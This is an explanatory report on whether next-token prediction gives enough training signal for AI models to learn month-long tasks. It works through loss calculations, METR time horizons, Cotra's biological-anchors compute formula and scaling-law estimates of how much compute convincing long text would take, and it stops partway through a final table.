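# Whether next-token prediction gives enough training signal for long tasks, and whether scaling stalls

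## What next-token prediction is and what counts as a long task

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their training by predicting the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code, which produces models that can answer questions, translate and program. Forecasters disagree about whether the same training on a larger scale can also produce models that carry out work lasting weeks. Some expect progress to slow well before that point, because text contains an enormous number of short examples to learn from and hardly any long ones.

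In December 2023, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, published *Will scaling work?*, a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic states this doubt directly, complaining that common benchmarks ignore jobs that last a month, for which models trained on next-token prediction have "very few effective data points to learn from". The word "effective" matters because a novel of 100,000 words gives a model more than 100,000 predictions to practise on but is only one example of somebody writing a novel.

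### The loss on one short sentence

A token is the unit in which a model processes text, usually a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon." and suppose, for simplicity, that each word and the full stop make one token. At every position the model receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

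loss = −ln p(correct token | all earlier tokens)

With invented but plausible probabilities, the sentence works out like this:

| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The | ferry | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The ferry | leaves | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The ferry leaves | at | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The ferry leaves at | noon | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| The ferry leaves at noon | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

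A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average here is 2.72 per token. Each training step computes which small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers would lower the average loss, then makes all those changes at once. The next step repeats this with a new batch of text.

Each token counts as a graded example because the text already contains the answer, so no human marking is needed. Each example also corrects the model's score for every candidate token. Suppose the text reads "The ferry leaves at noon", and after "at" the model gave "noon" a probability of 8% and "six" 30%. Training pushes up the score of "noon" in proportion to the 92 percentage points it fell short of 100%, and pushes down the score of every other candidate in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Neighbouring tokens provide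 much of the same information, so the token count overstates the number of separate examples. Even after a large discount for this overlap, a large training set still contains billions of them.

### One grade for a whole attempt

Outcome-based reinforcement learning, the other main way of training current models, grades the model much less often. The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and opens files, edits code, runs the program and responds to the output. One complete attempt is called an episode. At the end, a checker, such as a set of automatic tests, returns a reward, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a simple version, the training algorithm compares this reward with the average over several attempts at the same task, then makes every token in the attempt slightly more probable if the reward was above average and slightly less probable if it was below.

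If the model writes 200,000 tokens during a task, it gets one grade for all of them, whereas next-token training on a text of that length would give it one for each token. A good decision at token 3,000 and a pointless detour at token 90,000 receive the same credit, and it may take many more episodes to tell them apart. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The advantage of the single grade is that it measures whether the job got done, which the loss on a text does not.

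Long episodes also take a long time to run. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the example of video games. If each game takes ten hours, a million copies of the model playing in parallel would need more than a year to finish a billion games.

Someone or something must also be able to grade the result. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that any task a program can grade automatically can become a reinforcement-learning environment. Many long tasks can't be graded this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work whose success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

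### What a stall would be

A scaling law is an observed pattern in which a model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers multiply the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations), the amount of data and the size of the model. Each tenfold increase removes roughly the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. The gains are therefore predictable, but they shrink in absolute terms, and the loss approaches a floor because no model can predict everything a writer will write. Developers can use these curves to plan. For example, Dwarkesh Podcast notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models with up to 10,000 times less compute.

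Patel's Skeptic doubts that these loss curves track the abilities people care about. The loss could keep falling as predicted while the ability to do a month's work did not improve. In this report, a stall therefore means a lasting and marked slowdown in the capability gained from each further increase in training compute or data, so one disappointing model would not be enough.

The definition of a stall excludes slowdowns that happen because compute stops growing or grows more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* lists how much companies will spend, how quickly computation gets cheaper and how long training runs last among the drivers of compute growth. Any of these can level off, as can the supply of chips or electrical power, and a company can also decide to pause. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute makes the longest feasible task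 five times longer, and that compute grows tenfold every two years. If investors lose patience and the next tenfold increase takes four years, progress per year halves, but the increase still makes the longest feasible task five times longer, so this is a slowdown and not a stall. It would be a stall if the increase arrived on time but made the task only 1.2 times longer, and the following increase did no better. The two cases can look alike when task length is plotted against date, but plotting it against compute shows the difference.

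The Skeptic also worries about a shortage of text, but that is a problem of quantity, whereas the doubt about long tasks concerns the kind of training signal that text provides. Even if the internet were a thousand times larger, a model trained on it would still be graded one token at a time.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Writers on this subject use "horizon" for at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

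Sometimes "long" refers to context length, the maximum number of tokens a model can use as input when it predicts the next one. A model with a context of a million tokens can take in several long novels together, but that doesn't by itself mean it can write one.

Ajeya Cotra's "effective horizon length" for a training problem is the average amount of data a model has to process before training can establish, to some chosen degree of certainty, whether a small change has made the model better or worse (her definition is reproduced by AI Futures Project). Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. As she explained in an interview with Filan (2021), the report tries to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that could change the world as much as the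 industrial revolution did. She measures effective horizon length in subjective seconds, roughly the time a person would need to live through the same data. It is longer when reliable grades are sparse or noisy, when actions take a long time to play out, when luck affects the result, and when the most important situations are rare. Training needs more compute as the effective horizon gets longer.

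METR's time horizon measures the performance of a finished model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures task length because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step, according to its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

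METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task, or falls back on an estimate where it has no reliable times. The model then makes six separate runs at each task. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

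P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: at t = h the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein described some of the tasks to Filan. One, which takes a few seconds, is to pick the file likely to contain a password from a list of file names. Another, writing a short script to process a small table of data, takes an experienced person a few minutes. In a task of about eight hours, near the top of the original range, a machine-learning engineer repairs a neural network whose internal representation of words has been scrambled. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since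 updated METR's measurements, and Newsroom America reports that the new set of tasks includes far longer and more open-ended ones.

A time horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. METR's human times come from people who are new to the problem, closer to a freelancer than to somebody who knows the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the model can replace an employee for a day. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, although the estimated pace of growth hardly changes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for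 a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's rules also help define a long task. METR has in mind work like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that only someone who remembers the earlier work can understand. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Here, a long task means one that takes a skilled person days, weeks or more, with success becoming clear only near the end. The usual benchmark is a month, about 167 working hours, which is also the length the Skeptic had in mind.

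The idea is less clear at that length because most projects that last for months involve other people. METR admits it cannot say whether a model with a three-year horizon should be able to do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

The three meanings of a long task can differ widely, as in a search through ten million words for one particular sentence. The task is very long by context length, because a model would need a context of more than ten million tokens to take in the whole text at once. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 670 hours, or four working months, to read it all. METR still does not count it as a long task, because a thousand people could read 10,000 words each and finish in forty minutes. The task's effective horizon length depends on how the trainer grades it. If the trainer grades only whether the model found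 the sentence in the end, each grade requires 670 hours' worth of reading. If the trainer grades every passage separately, each grade requires a few minutes' worth or less.

So the doubt about scaling assumes a link between METR's meaning and Cotra's, namely that work that takes a person weeks also requires something like weeks of data for each usable grade. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the definitions, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is true.

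Pessimists argue that text contains so few examples of long work that models trained mainly to predict it will stall before they can do jobs that take weeks. Some people reply that predicting text well enough already requires the abilities that long tasks need, so models will become able to do longer tasks as their loss falls, even if long examples are rare. Others agree that text has too few long examples but expect reinforcement learning to make up for this by training models on their own attempts at longer and longer tasks.

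## The view that text holds too few examples of long work

The argument for a stall starts from how much practice models need and how little practice at long work they can get from text. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. Models need a great many examples to learn a skill well.
2. Next-token training grades every prediction of the next word, but hardly registers whether a long piece of work succeeded.
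3. Complete records of projects, with their dead ends and eventual results, are rare in text.
4. Skill at long tasks should therefore lag behind skill at short ones, and then level off.

The best supported of these claims is that AI systems need many examples. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report on transformative AI (TAI), compares how much people and programs practice. People can become professional players of the strategy game StarCraft after a few years of training, while the program AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. OpenAI Five trained on 7,000 years' worth of the team game Dota. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, processed 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, but it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that consists of working with language.

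These totals are for learning from scratch, though. They don't show how many long projects a model needs in its training data once it can already write, program and plan an afternoon's work.

Next-token training gives a model very little credit for keeping track of a long story. Suppose an engineer keeps a 200,000-token diary of a year-long project. In March she notes that a supplier seems unreliable, and in November the project fails for that reason. Remembering the March entry might help a model predict 50 tokens of the November one, or 0.025% of the diary, whereas good grammar helps almost everywhere. Cotra expected models to be best at whatever they practise most, and so to make more mistakes in logical consistency across a long narrative than in grammar.

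For most projects, people publish only the finished paper or the working program, and the weeks of failed attempts stay in their heads or in private messages. The problem is worse in some fields than in others. Cotra (2022) pointed out in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that most of the reasoning behind computer code shows up somewhere in the code. A biology paper, by contrast, leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that went into it.

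Suppose a training set has 15 trillion tokens, and a full record of a month-long project takes a million, which is between one and two tokens for every working second. If the training set consisted entirely of such records, it would hold 15 million of them but provide 15 trillion next-token predictions, a million times as many. But most text is nothing like a project record. If one token in a thousand belonged to one, the model would have 15,000 complete projects to learn from.

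### From a lag to a stall

A scarcity of long examples can explain why models learn long tasks later than short ones, but it explains much less well why progress would level off. Suppose again that one token in a thousand belongs to a project record, and that a model needs 100,000 records of a given length to learn tasks of that length. The 15 billion tokens of project records could make up 150,000 records of 100,000 tokens each, but only 15,000 records of a million tokens each, so the model learns the shorter projects and fails at the month-long ones. With ten times as much text of the same kind, it would have 150,000 records of a million tokens each and could learn the month-long projects too. Each tenfold increase in text makes the longest learnable task ten times longer.

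Records of long projects probably become rarer with length even faster than this, because few people write down months of work as they go. Suppose the share of text that belongs to project records falls tenfold whenever the projects get ten times longer. Then making the longest task ten times longer takes a hundred times as much text. Ten times as much text makes the longest task only about three times longer, so progress is slower but still doesn't level off.

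For a shortage of long examples to stall scaling, at least one of three things has to be true. Developers could run out of new text, or complete records of month-long projects could be so rare that more ordinary text adds practically none. Larger models might also need more examples of everything, so that the requirement grows along with the supply. In addition, skill at short tasks would have to fail to carry over to long ones.

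### Cotra's formula for the cost of long examples

Cotra analyzed long tasks in terms of computation, using effective horizon length, which is the amount of data needed in training to judge a small change to the model. It is measured in subjective seconds. For a language model, one subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, according to *grokking bioanchors*, a guide to her report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If the task is to judge whether a sentence is true or false, the horizon might be only the length of the sentence.

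The amount of computation needed to train a model is then

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

where:

- F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- K and α are constants that describe how the number of examples a model needs grows with its size. K × P^α is that number of examples, and each example is H seconds long.

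The total experience in seconds is therefore H × K × P^α, and multiplying it by F gives the total number of operations. With α at about 0.8, a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many examples.

Cotra tried the formula on a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She put the horizon at one hour (H = 3,600), because people usually need hours of play to get good at a new game. She guessed that the model would need to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per subjective second, and she set K at 1,700. K × P^α is then about 65 billion examples, each an hour long, and training takes about 2 × 10^25 operations in total. (Her report prints 10^11 in place of P in this line, but her total fits 3 billion.) That would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thought explained why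 nobody had trained such a model.

Under the same formula, if H rises from one second to one working month (167 hours, or 601,200 seconds) and everything else stays the same, the compute rises by a factor of about 600,000. A training run that cost $100 million with one-second examples would cost $60 trillion with month-long ones, or about half of what the world economy produces in a year.

Cotra did not claim to know what H would be for a transformative model. She called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She split the possibilities into three ranges and estimated the training compute for each, using the algorithms of 2020:

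| Range | Effective horizon length (H) | Median H | Median training compute (operations) | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | about 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

She spread the remaining 35% over estimates derived in other ways, such as from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and over the chance that all the estimates were too low. Her report starts the long range at 8.8 hours, apparently by mistake, since she meant each range to span a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI starts it at a million seconds, or 1.7 weeks. These weeks count all 168 hours, so a working month falls near the top of the medium range.

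GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, a hundred million times fewer than even the short-range median. The gap exists mainly because Cotra assumed a transformative model would be somewhat larger than a human brain.

She took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution had built this ability into animals over generations lasting months or years. Finding out which of two nearly identical animals learns better may require watching both for much of a lifetime, and she thought the same could be true of two nearly identical models. Her reason had little to do with what text contains.

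Cotra's formula also assumes that developers have or can make billions of long examples, and it gives only the computation needed to run a model through them. According to the scarcity argument, developers neither have nor can make that many, so the argument would still apply if computation were free. Someone could also accept Cotra's formula and reject the scarcity argument, on the grounds that simulated environments can supply as many long examples as developers can pay for.

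### How many of the examples must be long

The factor of 600,000 assumes that every example lasts a month, but real training mixes examples of different lengths. If 1% last a working month and the rest last a second, the average is about 6,000 seconds, or 1.7 hours. If only one in a million lasts a month, the average is 1.6 seconds, and long tasks add about 60% to the resources needed for training. Making the long examples ten times rarer reduces the resources they need as much as making them ten times shorter.

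Cotra had heard three opinions about that share. Some people expected training to consist almost entirely of predicting the next piece of data, because this would build concepts that transfer to other skills with a little extra training. Others thought that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data would have to be long, and that these examples would use almost all the training compute. A third, intermediate view was that examples become steadily rarer as they get longer. Cotra calculated the average length under this view, using lengths from one second to a billion seconds. If 80% of the examples have the shortest length, 80% of the rest have the next shortest, and so on, the average is 15 minutes. With 20% instead of 80%, it is 4.4 years. She was initially closest to the second view but ended up very unsure.

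In one of her examples, a program succeeds at a long task with little practice at that length. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five reached a high level with a training horizon of about two minutes. It fought so well from moment to moment that its mediocre strategy over the whole game didn't matter much. If ordinary work resembles Dota, where fast, precise play can make up for a poor plan, this suggests that short training could be enough. The example is less reassuring about research projects that fail because the team chose the wrong question in the first week.

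In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she reconsidered how long a training horizon it would need. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. Now she thought that automating most of the research and engineering behind AI would be enough, because that would speed up everything else. She thought short-horizon training might be enough for this work, since there is a vast amount of code to learn from and many machine learning experiments give quick results. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model of roughly brain size, with a horizon of about one second, would be enough.

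She had lowered the bar for what a transformative model must be able to do, and efficient learning of new skills could come later. In two years she had seen hardly any evidence that long training took less compute than she had thought, and she had not concluded that it did.

One change, however, raised the estimate of how much data is needed. She had based α largely on a 2020 study of scaling. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best amount of data grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, a result named after their model Chinchilla. That makes α equal to 1, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as many examples instead of 6.3 times. If the same holds for long examples, which nobody had shown, scaling up a model makes the shortage of project records worse.

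### Why people manage with so little practice

People also have far more practice at short tasks than at long ones, yet they can run projects that last for years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to explain the difference in a 2025 post for AI Futures Project.

He guesses that perhaps 90% of training is next-token prediction, 9% is simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% is everything else. Developers favour short tasks because these are easy to grade and take little time and computing power. Founding a company or leading a political campaign takes years, and a model in a data centre can't practise either a billion times a day. By adulthood, in contrast, a person has written term papers, finished video games and kept up friendships.

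Alexander acknowledges that this can't be the whole explanation, because a determined company could have a model write more term papers than any student ever will. He therefore adds that people have two deeper advantages. Evolution trained their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years on long tasks such as finding mates and avoiding predators, and people learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do.

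It is hard to estimate how much of an advantage evolution gives humans. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, which is tiny compared with the number of connections in a brain, so evolution cannot have passed on many detailed lessons. Cotra took this as a possible hint that there is relatively little to learn over horizons of several years. If so, a model that already has the skills for short tasks might need relatively few long examples to learn the rest.

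The difference in data efficiency matters more for the scarcity argument. Somebody who finishes a month-long project every month for 40 years completes 480, and most people are competent long before that. The invented training set has 15,000 project records, which is too few only for a learner that needs many more examples than a person does. The scarcity argument therefore depends on models continuing to learn long tasks as inefficiently as they learned language and games. AI Futures Project notes that companies are working hard on data efficiency.

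Alexander used this to explain why models were worse at long tasks than at short ones, but he did not predict a stall. At the time, METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling every seven months, and he thought the pace might increase. His reason was that people use general abilities such as planning and organisation to break long projects into smaller goals. He expected that once a model had those abilities, going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks would take fewer new skills than going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, although both are increases of roughly 100,000 times.

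### Who expects a stall

The clearest statement that scaling will fail comes from the Skeptic, a fictional character in a debate that Patel wrote for Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. The Skeptic makes the point about month-long jobs only briefly, citing models' low scores at the time on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. He spends far more time on the quantity of text. He estimates that training a model able to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 operations and 100,000 times more data than seems to exist.

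He also argues that models can't make up the shortage by generating their own training data. AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because a game of Go has a winner, he says, but there is no such test for a new piece of reasoning. The Believer replies that models have come astonishingly far even though the loss on next-token prediction has almost nothing to do with the jobs people want done. He expects self-generated data to work too, and to make up for any shortage.

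Patel leaned towards the Believer. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead by 2040 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that could automate most cognitive labour. He gave a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right about language models and anything similar. That 30% covers the Skeptic's whole case, including the shortage of data and the charge that models merely memorise, so it isn't Patel's estimate of the chance that long tasks in particular cause a stall.

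He rejected part of the scarcity argument. He thought a model that reached the lowest possible loss would be smart enough to automate most cognitive labour, so next-token prediction would be sufficient in principle. But he worried that no model would get close to that loss without some form of self-generated data.

Cotra did not predict a stall either. She thought there was about an 80% chance that a transformative model could be trained with 2020 algorithms using no more compute than her long-horizon estimate. H affects when that much compute becomes affordable. In her formula, longer tasks take more compute to train on, but the returns to compute don't diminish. If the model stays the same size, ten times the compute allows examples ten times longer.

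### Why Cotra's forecast ran late

Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible, and most of the estimates he was hearing fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If her treatment of horizons had caused the forecast's error, that would count against the idea that long tasks need so much training, but Alexander attributes most of the error to other causes.

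He relies on a comparison by John Crox, who checked the forecast and a 2023 extension of it by Tom Davidson against data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But they had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the improvement in what developers can get from the same amount of computation. They expected about 30% a year, and it was about 200%. Together with the growth in computation itself, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

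Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecast. Her estimate came mostly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because she suspected that progress on narrow, well-defined tests would overstate progress towards a transformative model. Later research found that the measured pace can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task.

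In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander argues that the choice of horizon matters little because the high and low estimates largely cancel out. The estimate he finds most plausible assumes a model about as powerful as a brain and a horizon of hours to days. It is close to the average of all the estimates, and using it alone barely changes the forecast date.

He also writes that METR's results have ruled out the estimate based on a horizon of seconds, since models can already do tasks that take people an hour or more. This confuses METR's horizon with Cotra's. Her short range refers to how quickly a better model can be distinguished from a worse one during training. A model that learned entirely from second-by-second feedback and could then do an hour's work would be evidence for the short range. But developers now also train models on longer attempts, so METR's results don't settle whether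 the short range is right.

Making up a factor of 600,000 takes a little over ten years at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, and less than six at 10.7-fold. Needing a working month of data for every example would therefore delay a forecast by several years, if the growth continues and better algorithms help with long examples as much as with short ones. Spending can't grow at that pace forever. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that no training run would cost more than 1% of the largest economy's annual output. Once spending reaches such a limit, the rest of the factor has to come from cheaper computation and better algorithms.

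## The view that predicting text well enough covers long tasks too

People who expect text prediction to be enough reply that a single token can depend on a very long piece of work. Suppose a mathematician's forty pages of notes end with "so the answer is 17". A model will give "17" a high probability only if it has followed the forty pages or can redo the work in them. The result line of a laboratory report and the verdict at the end of a trial transcript depend on earlier work in the same way. On this view, it doesn't matter much that text contains few complete projects, because an enormous number of its tokens depend on long pieces of work.

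### Prediction as compression

Supporters often explain the idea in terms of compression. Any model that gives probabilities for the next token can be used to shrink a file, because a standard coding method stores a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so likely tokens take up almost no space. The invented probabilities for "The ferry leaves at noon." give a total loss of 16.4 nats (the unit for losses in natural logarithms), which is about 24 bits, or 3 bytes. The sentence takes 25 bytes as plain characters. A lower loss means a smaller file, and producing the smallest possible file would require using every regularity in the text, including regularities in the world that people were writing about.

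The Believer in Patel's debate on Dwarkesh Podcast applies this to textbooks. If a model has to predict how a cut-off argument in a physics book continues, the most compact thing it can store is the physics. As evidence, he says that training on computer code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that they pick up something general. He also cites researchers who trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules, and could then reconstruct the board position from the network's internals. The Othello result shows that prediction can teach a network to track a changing situation, but a game lasts at most 60 moves.

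The Skeptic replies that compression is a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and knowing it afterwards made him no more intelligent. If training did the compressing, the finished model may hold the result without being able to discover anything comparable. This matters for research projects, which often depend on finding patterns that nobody has written down. The Believer has no theory to counter this, but says that scaling has kept working and that engineers built steam engines a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics.

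Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is probably the best-known supporter of the compression argument. In an interview with Patel, he disputed the claim that next-token prediction can at most match human performance. He argued that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that led somebody to write it, and that a model with that understanding could work out what an exceptionally wise and capable person would do, even if no such person had ever lived. But he thought it quite likely that the final form of AGI would differ from the models of the time and combine several older ideas. In December 2024 he told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end.

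### Why the last bits might matter most

The fullest version of the argument is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the writer known as Gwern published after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. It describes roughly what a model has learned at each level of loss, measured in bits per character:

| Loss | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: it guesses blindly |
| 5 | Match the frequencies of letters and spaces |
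| 3 to 4 | Spell real words, use punctuation and plurals |
| Under 3 | Predict which words occur near each other |
| About 2 | Write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Predict as well as people do |

The later improvements are tiny in absolute terms. Gwern gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit over the sentence's 73 characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern estimates that a model loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit by forgetting, ten sentences later, whether a character is alive.

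The engineer's year-long diary gives a similar result. Suppose using the March entry about the unreliable supplier raises the probability of each of 50 tokens in November from 5% to 50%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The total reduction is 115 nats, but averaged over 200,000 tokens it is 0.0006 nats per token. A model that didn't use the March entry would therefore have almost the same average loss as one that did.

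Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, mistakes in them no longer contribute much to training, and correcting the remaining errors increasingly takes reasoning. The essay compares this with ordinary life, where almost everybody handles almost every daily action equally well, but one bad decision among millions can put a person in prison. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly says that on hard problems, the last few tokens a model gets wrong can determine whether it finds the solution.

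The errors that remain late in training are rare, but they need not involve deep reasoning. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes scaling laws mainly to natural data, in which features become rarer according to a power law. Better models learn more of the rare features. Long-range reasoning is among them, but so are facts such as ferry timetables, street names and minor football scores, and a model can lower its loss for a long time by memorising these facts.

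Gwern had also worried that subtle skills such as logical reasoning might need more text than exists before they stood out from the noise, or that models might keep absorbing facts and never get any further. GPT-3 weakened these doubts because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. But those tasks were a few lines long, so they don't show that the same thing happens with work that takes weeks.

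### From loss to length

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turned the idea into a calculation known as the direct approach. They estimated how much text a model can write before an expert can tell that a person didn't write it, and how much training that takes.

Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and knows how likely a person and the model each were to write every token. The judge starts with even odds. If a person would write the next word with a probability of 4% and the model with a probability of 2%, the odds double in favour of the person, which adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the logarithm of the odds. Other words move the odds back again. If a person really wrote the text, the average movement per token is

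average of (ln p_person − ln p_model) = model's loss − entropy of human text = r

The entropy is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The difference, r, is the model's reducible loss. The logarithm of the odds starts at zero and moves by about r per token, so the number of tokens the judge needs to reach odds of 10 to 1 is roughly

T ≈ ln 10 / r

The odds fluctuate, so some trials may end sooner than others. If the model wrote the text, the odds drift the other way, at nearly the same speed if the model is already close to human text. Halving r therefore doubles the length of text that passes for human. Real judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that these judges need s times as many tokens as the ideal judge, and call s the slowdown factor.

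The value of r comes from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their own models in 2022:

r = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constants are A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Epoch AI prints A as 306, but 406 matches a simplified formula for the same law in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024). The choice hardly affects the comparison below.

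Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The second column gives it 100 times more of each:

| | Chinchilla | 100 times more of each |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (6 × N × D operations) | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^27 |
| Loss due to limited size (nats per token) | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Loss due to limited data (nats per token) | 0.163 | 0.045 |
| Reducible loss, r (nats per token) | 0.247 | 0.062 |
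| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 9 | 37 |
| Tokens a judge ten times slower needs | 93 | 369 |

Liu's simplified formula implies that each hundredfold increase in compute roughly doubles the length of the convincing text, so ten thousand times the compute makes it about four times longer. The formula is r = 1070 / C^0.154, where C is the number of operations, and it assumes that developers divide the compute between model size and data in the best way.

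### The price of a scientific paper

The Skeptic's figure of 10^35 operations comes from this kind of calculation. According to a footnote in the debate, it is the compute needed to scale up a current model until it could write a text the length of a scientific paper that readers could not tell from a person's work.

The figure follows if, for example, a paper has 5,600 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the average, and the judge needs ten times as many tokens as an ideal one. For the text to go undetected for that long, r has to fall to 10 × 2.3 / 5,600 = 0.0041 nats per token, a sixtieth of Chinchilla's. Liu's formula then gives about 1.5 × 10^35 operations.

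Liu reached a similar number by starting from GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. On the same assumptions, GPT-4 should be able to write about 150 words that pass for human. A 4,000-word paper is 27 times longer, and training a model to pass for human at that length would take two billion times as much compute, or 4 × 10^34 operations. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the larger model would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first AGI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

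Epoch AI put the same approach into a simulation that also projected growth in spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The simulation's median date for transformative AI was 2029, although Epoch AI warned that this was the output of a simple extrapolation and not its considered view. Optimists and pessimists can both use the formula because it gives a finite compute requirement for any length of text, but that requirement grows about three million times larger when the text is ten times longer.

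Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* supports the pessimists' reading by comparing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and in most fields people would consider a method a failure if it needed that much more input to make visible progress. In Liu's formula, 70 times the compute makes convincing text only 1.9 times longer. Users noticed a large improvement each time, so either doubling the length of convincing text makes a large difference or that length is a poor measure of what a model can do.

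The result also depends heavily on how good the judge is. The next table applies Liu's formula with slowdown factors of 10, which Liu chose, and 53, the median from a poll at Epoch AI.

| Length of text | Judge 10 times slower than ideal | Judge 53 times slower than ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Short article, 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Scientific paper, 5,600 tokens | 1.5 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^30 |
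| Record of a month-long project, 1 million tokens | 6 × 10^49 | 10^45 |

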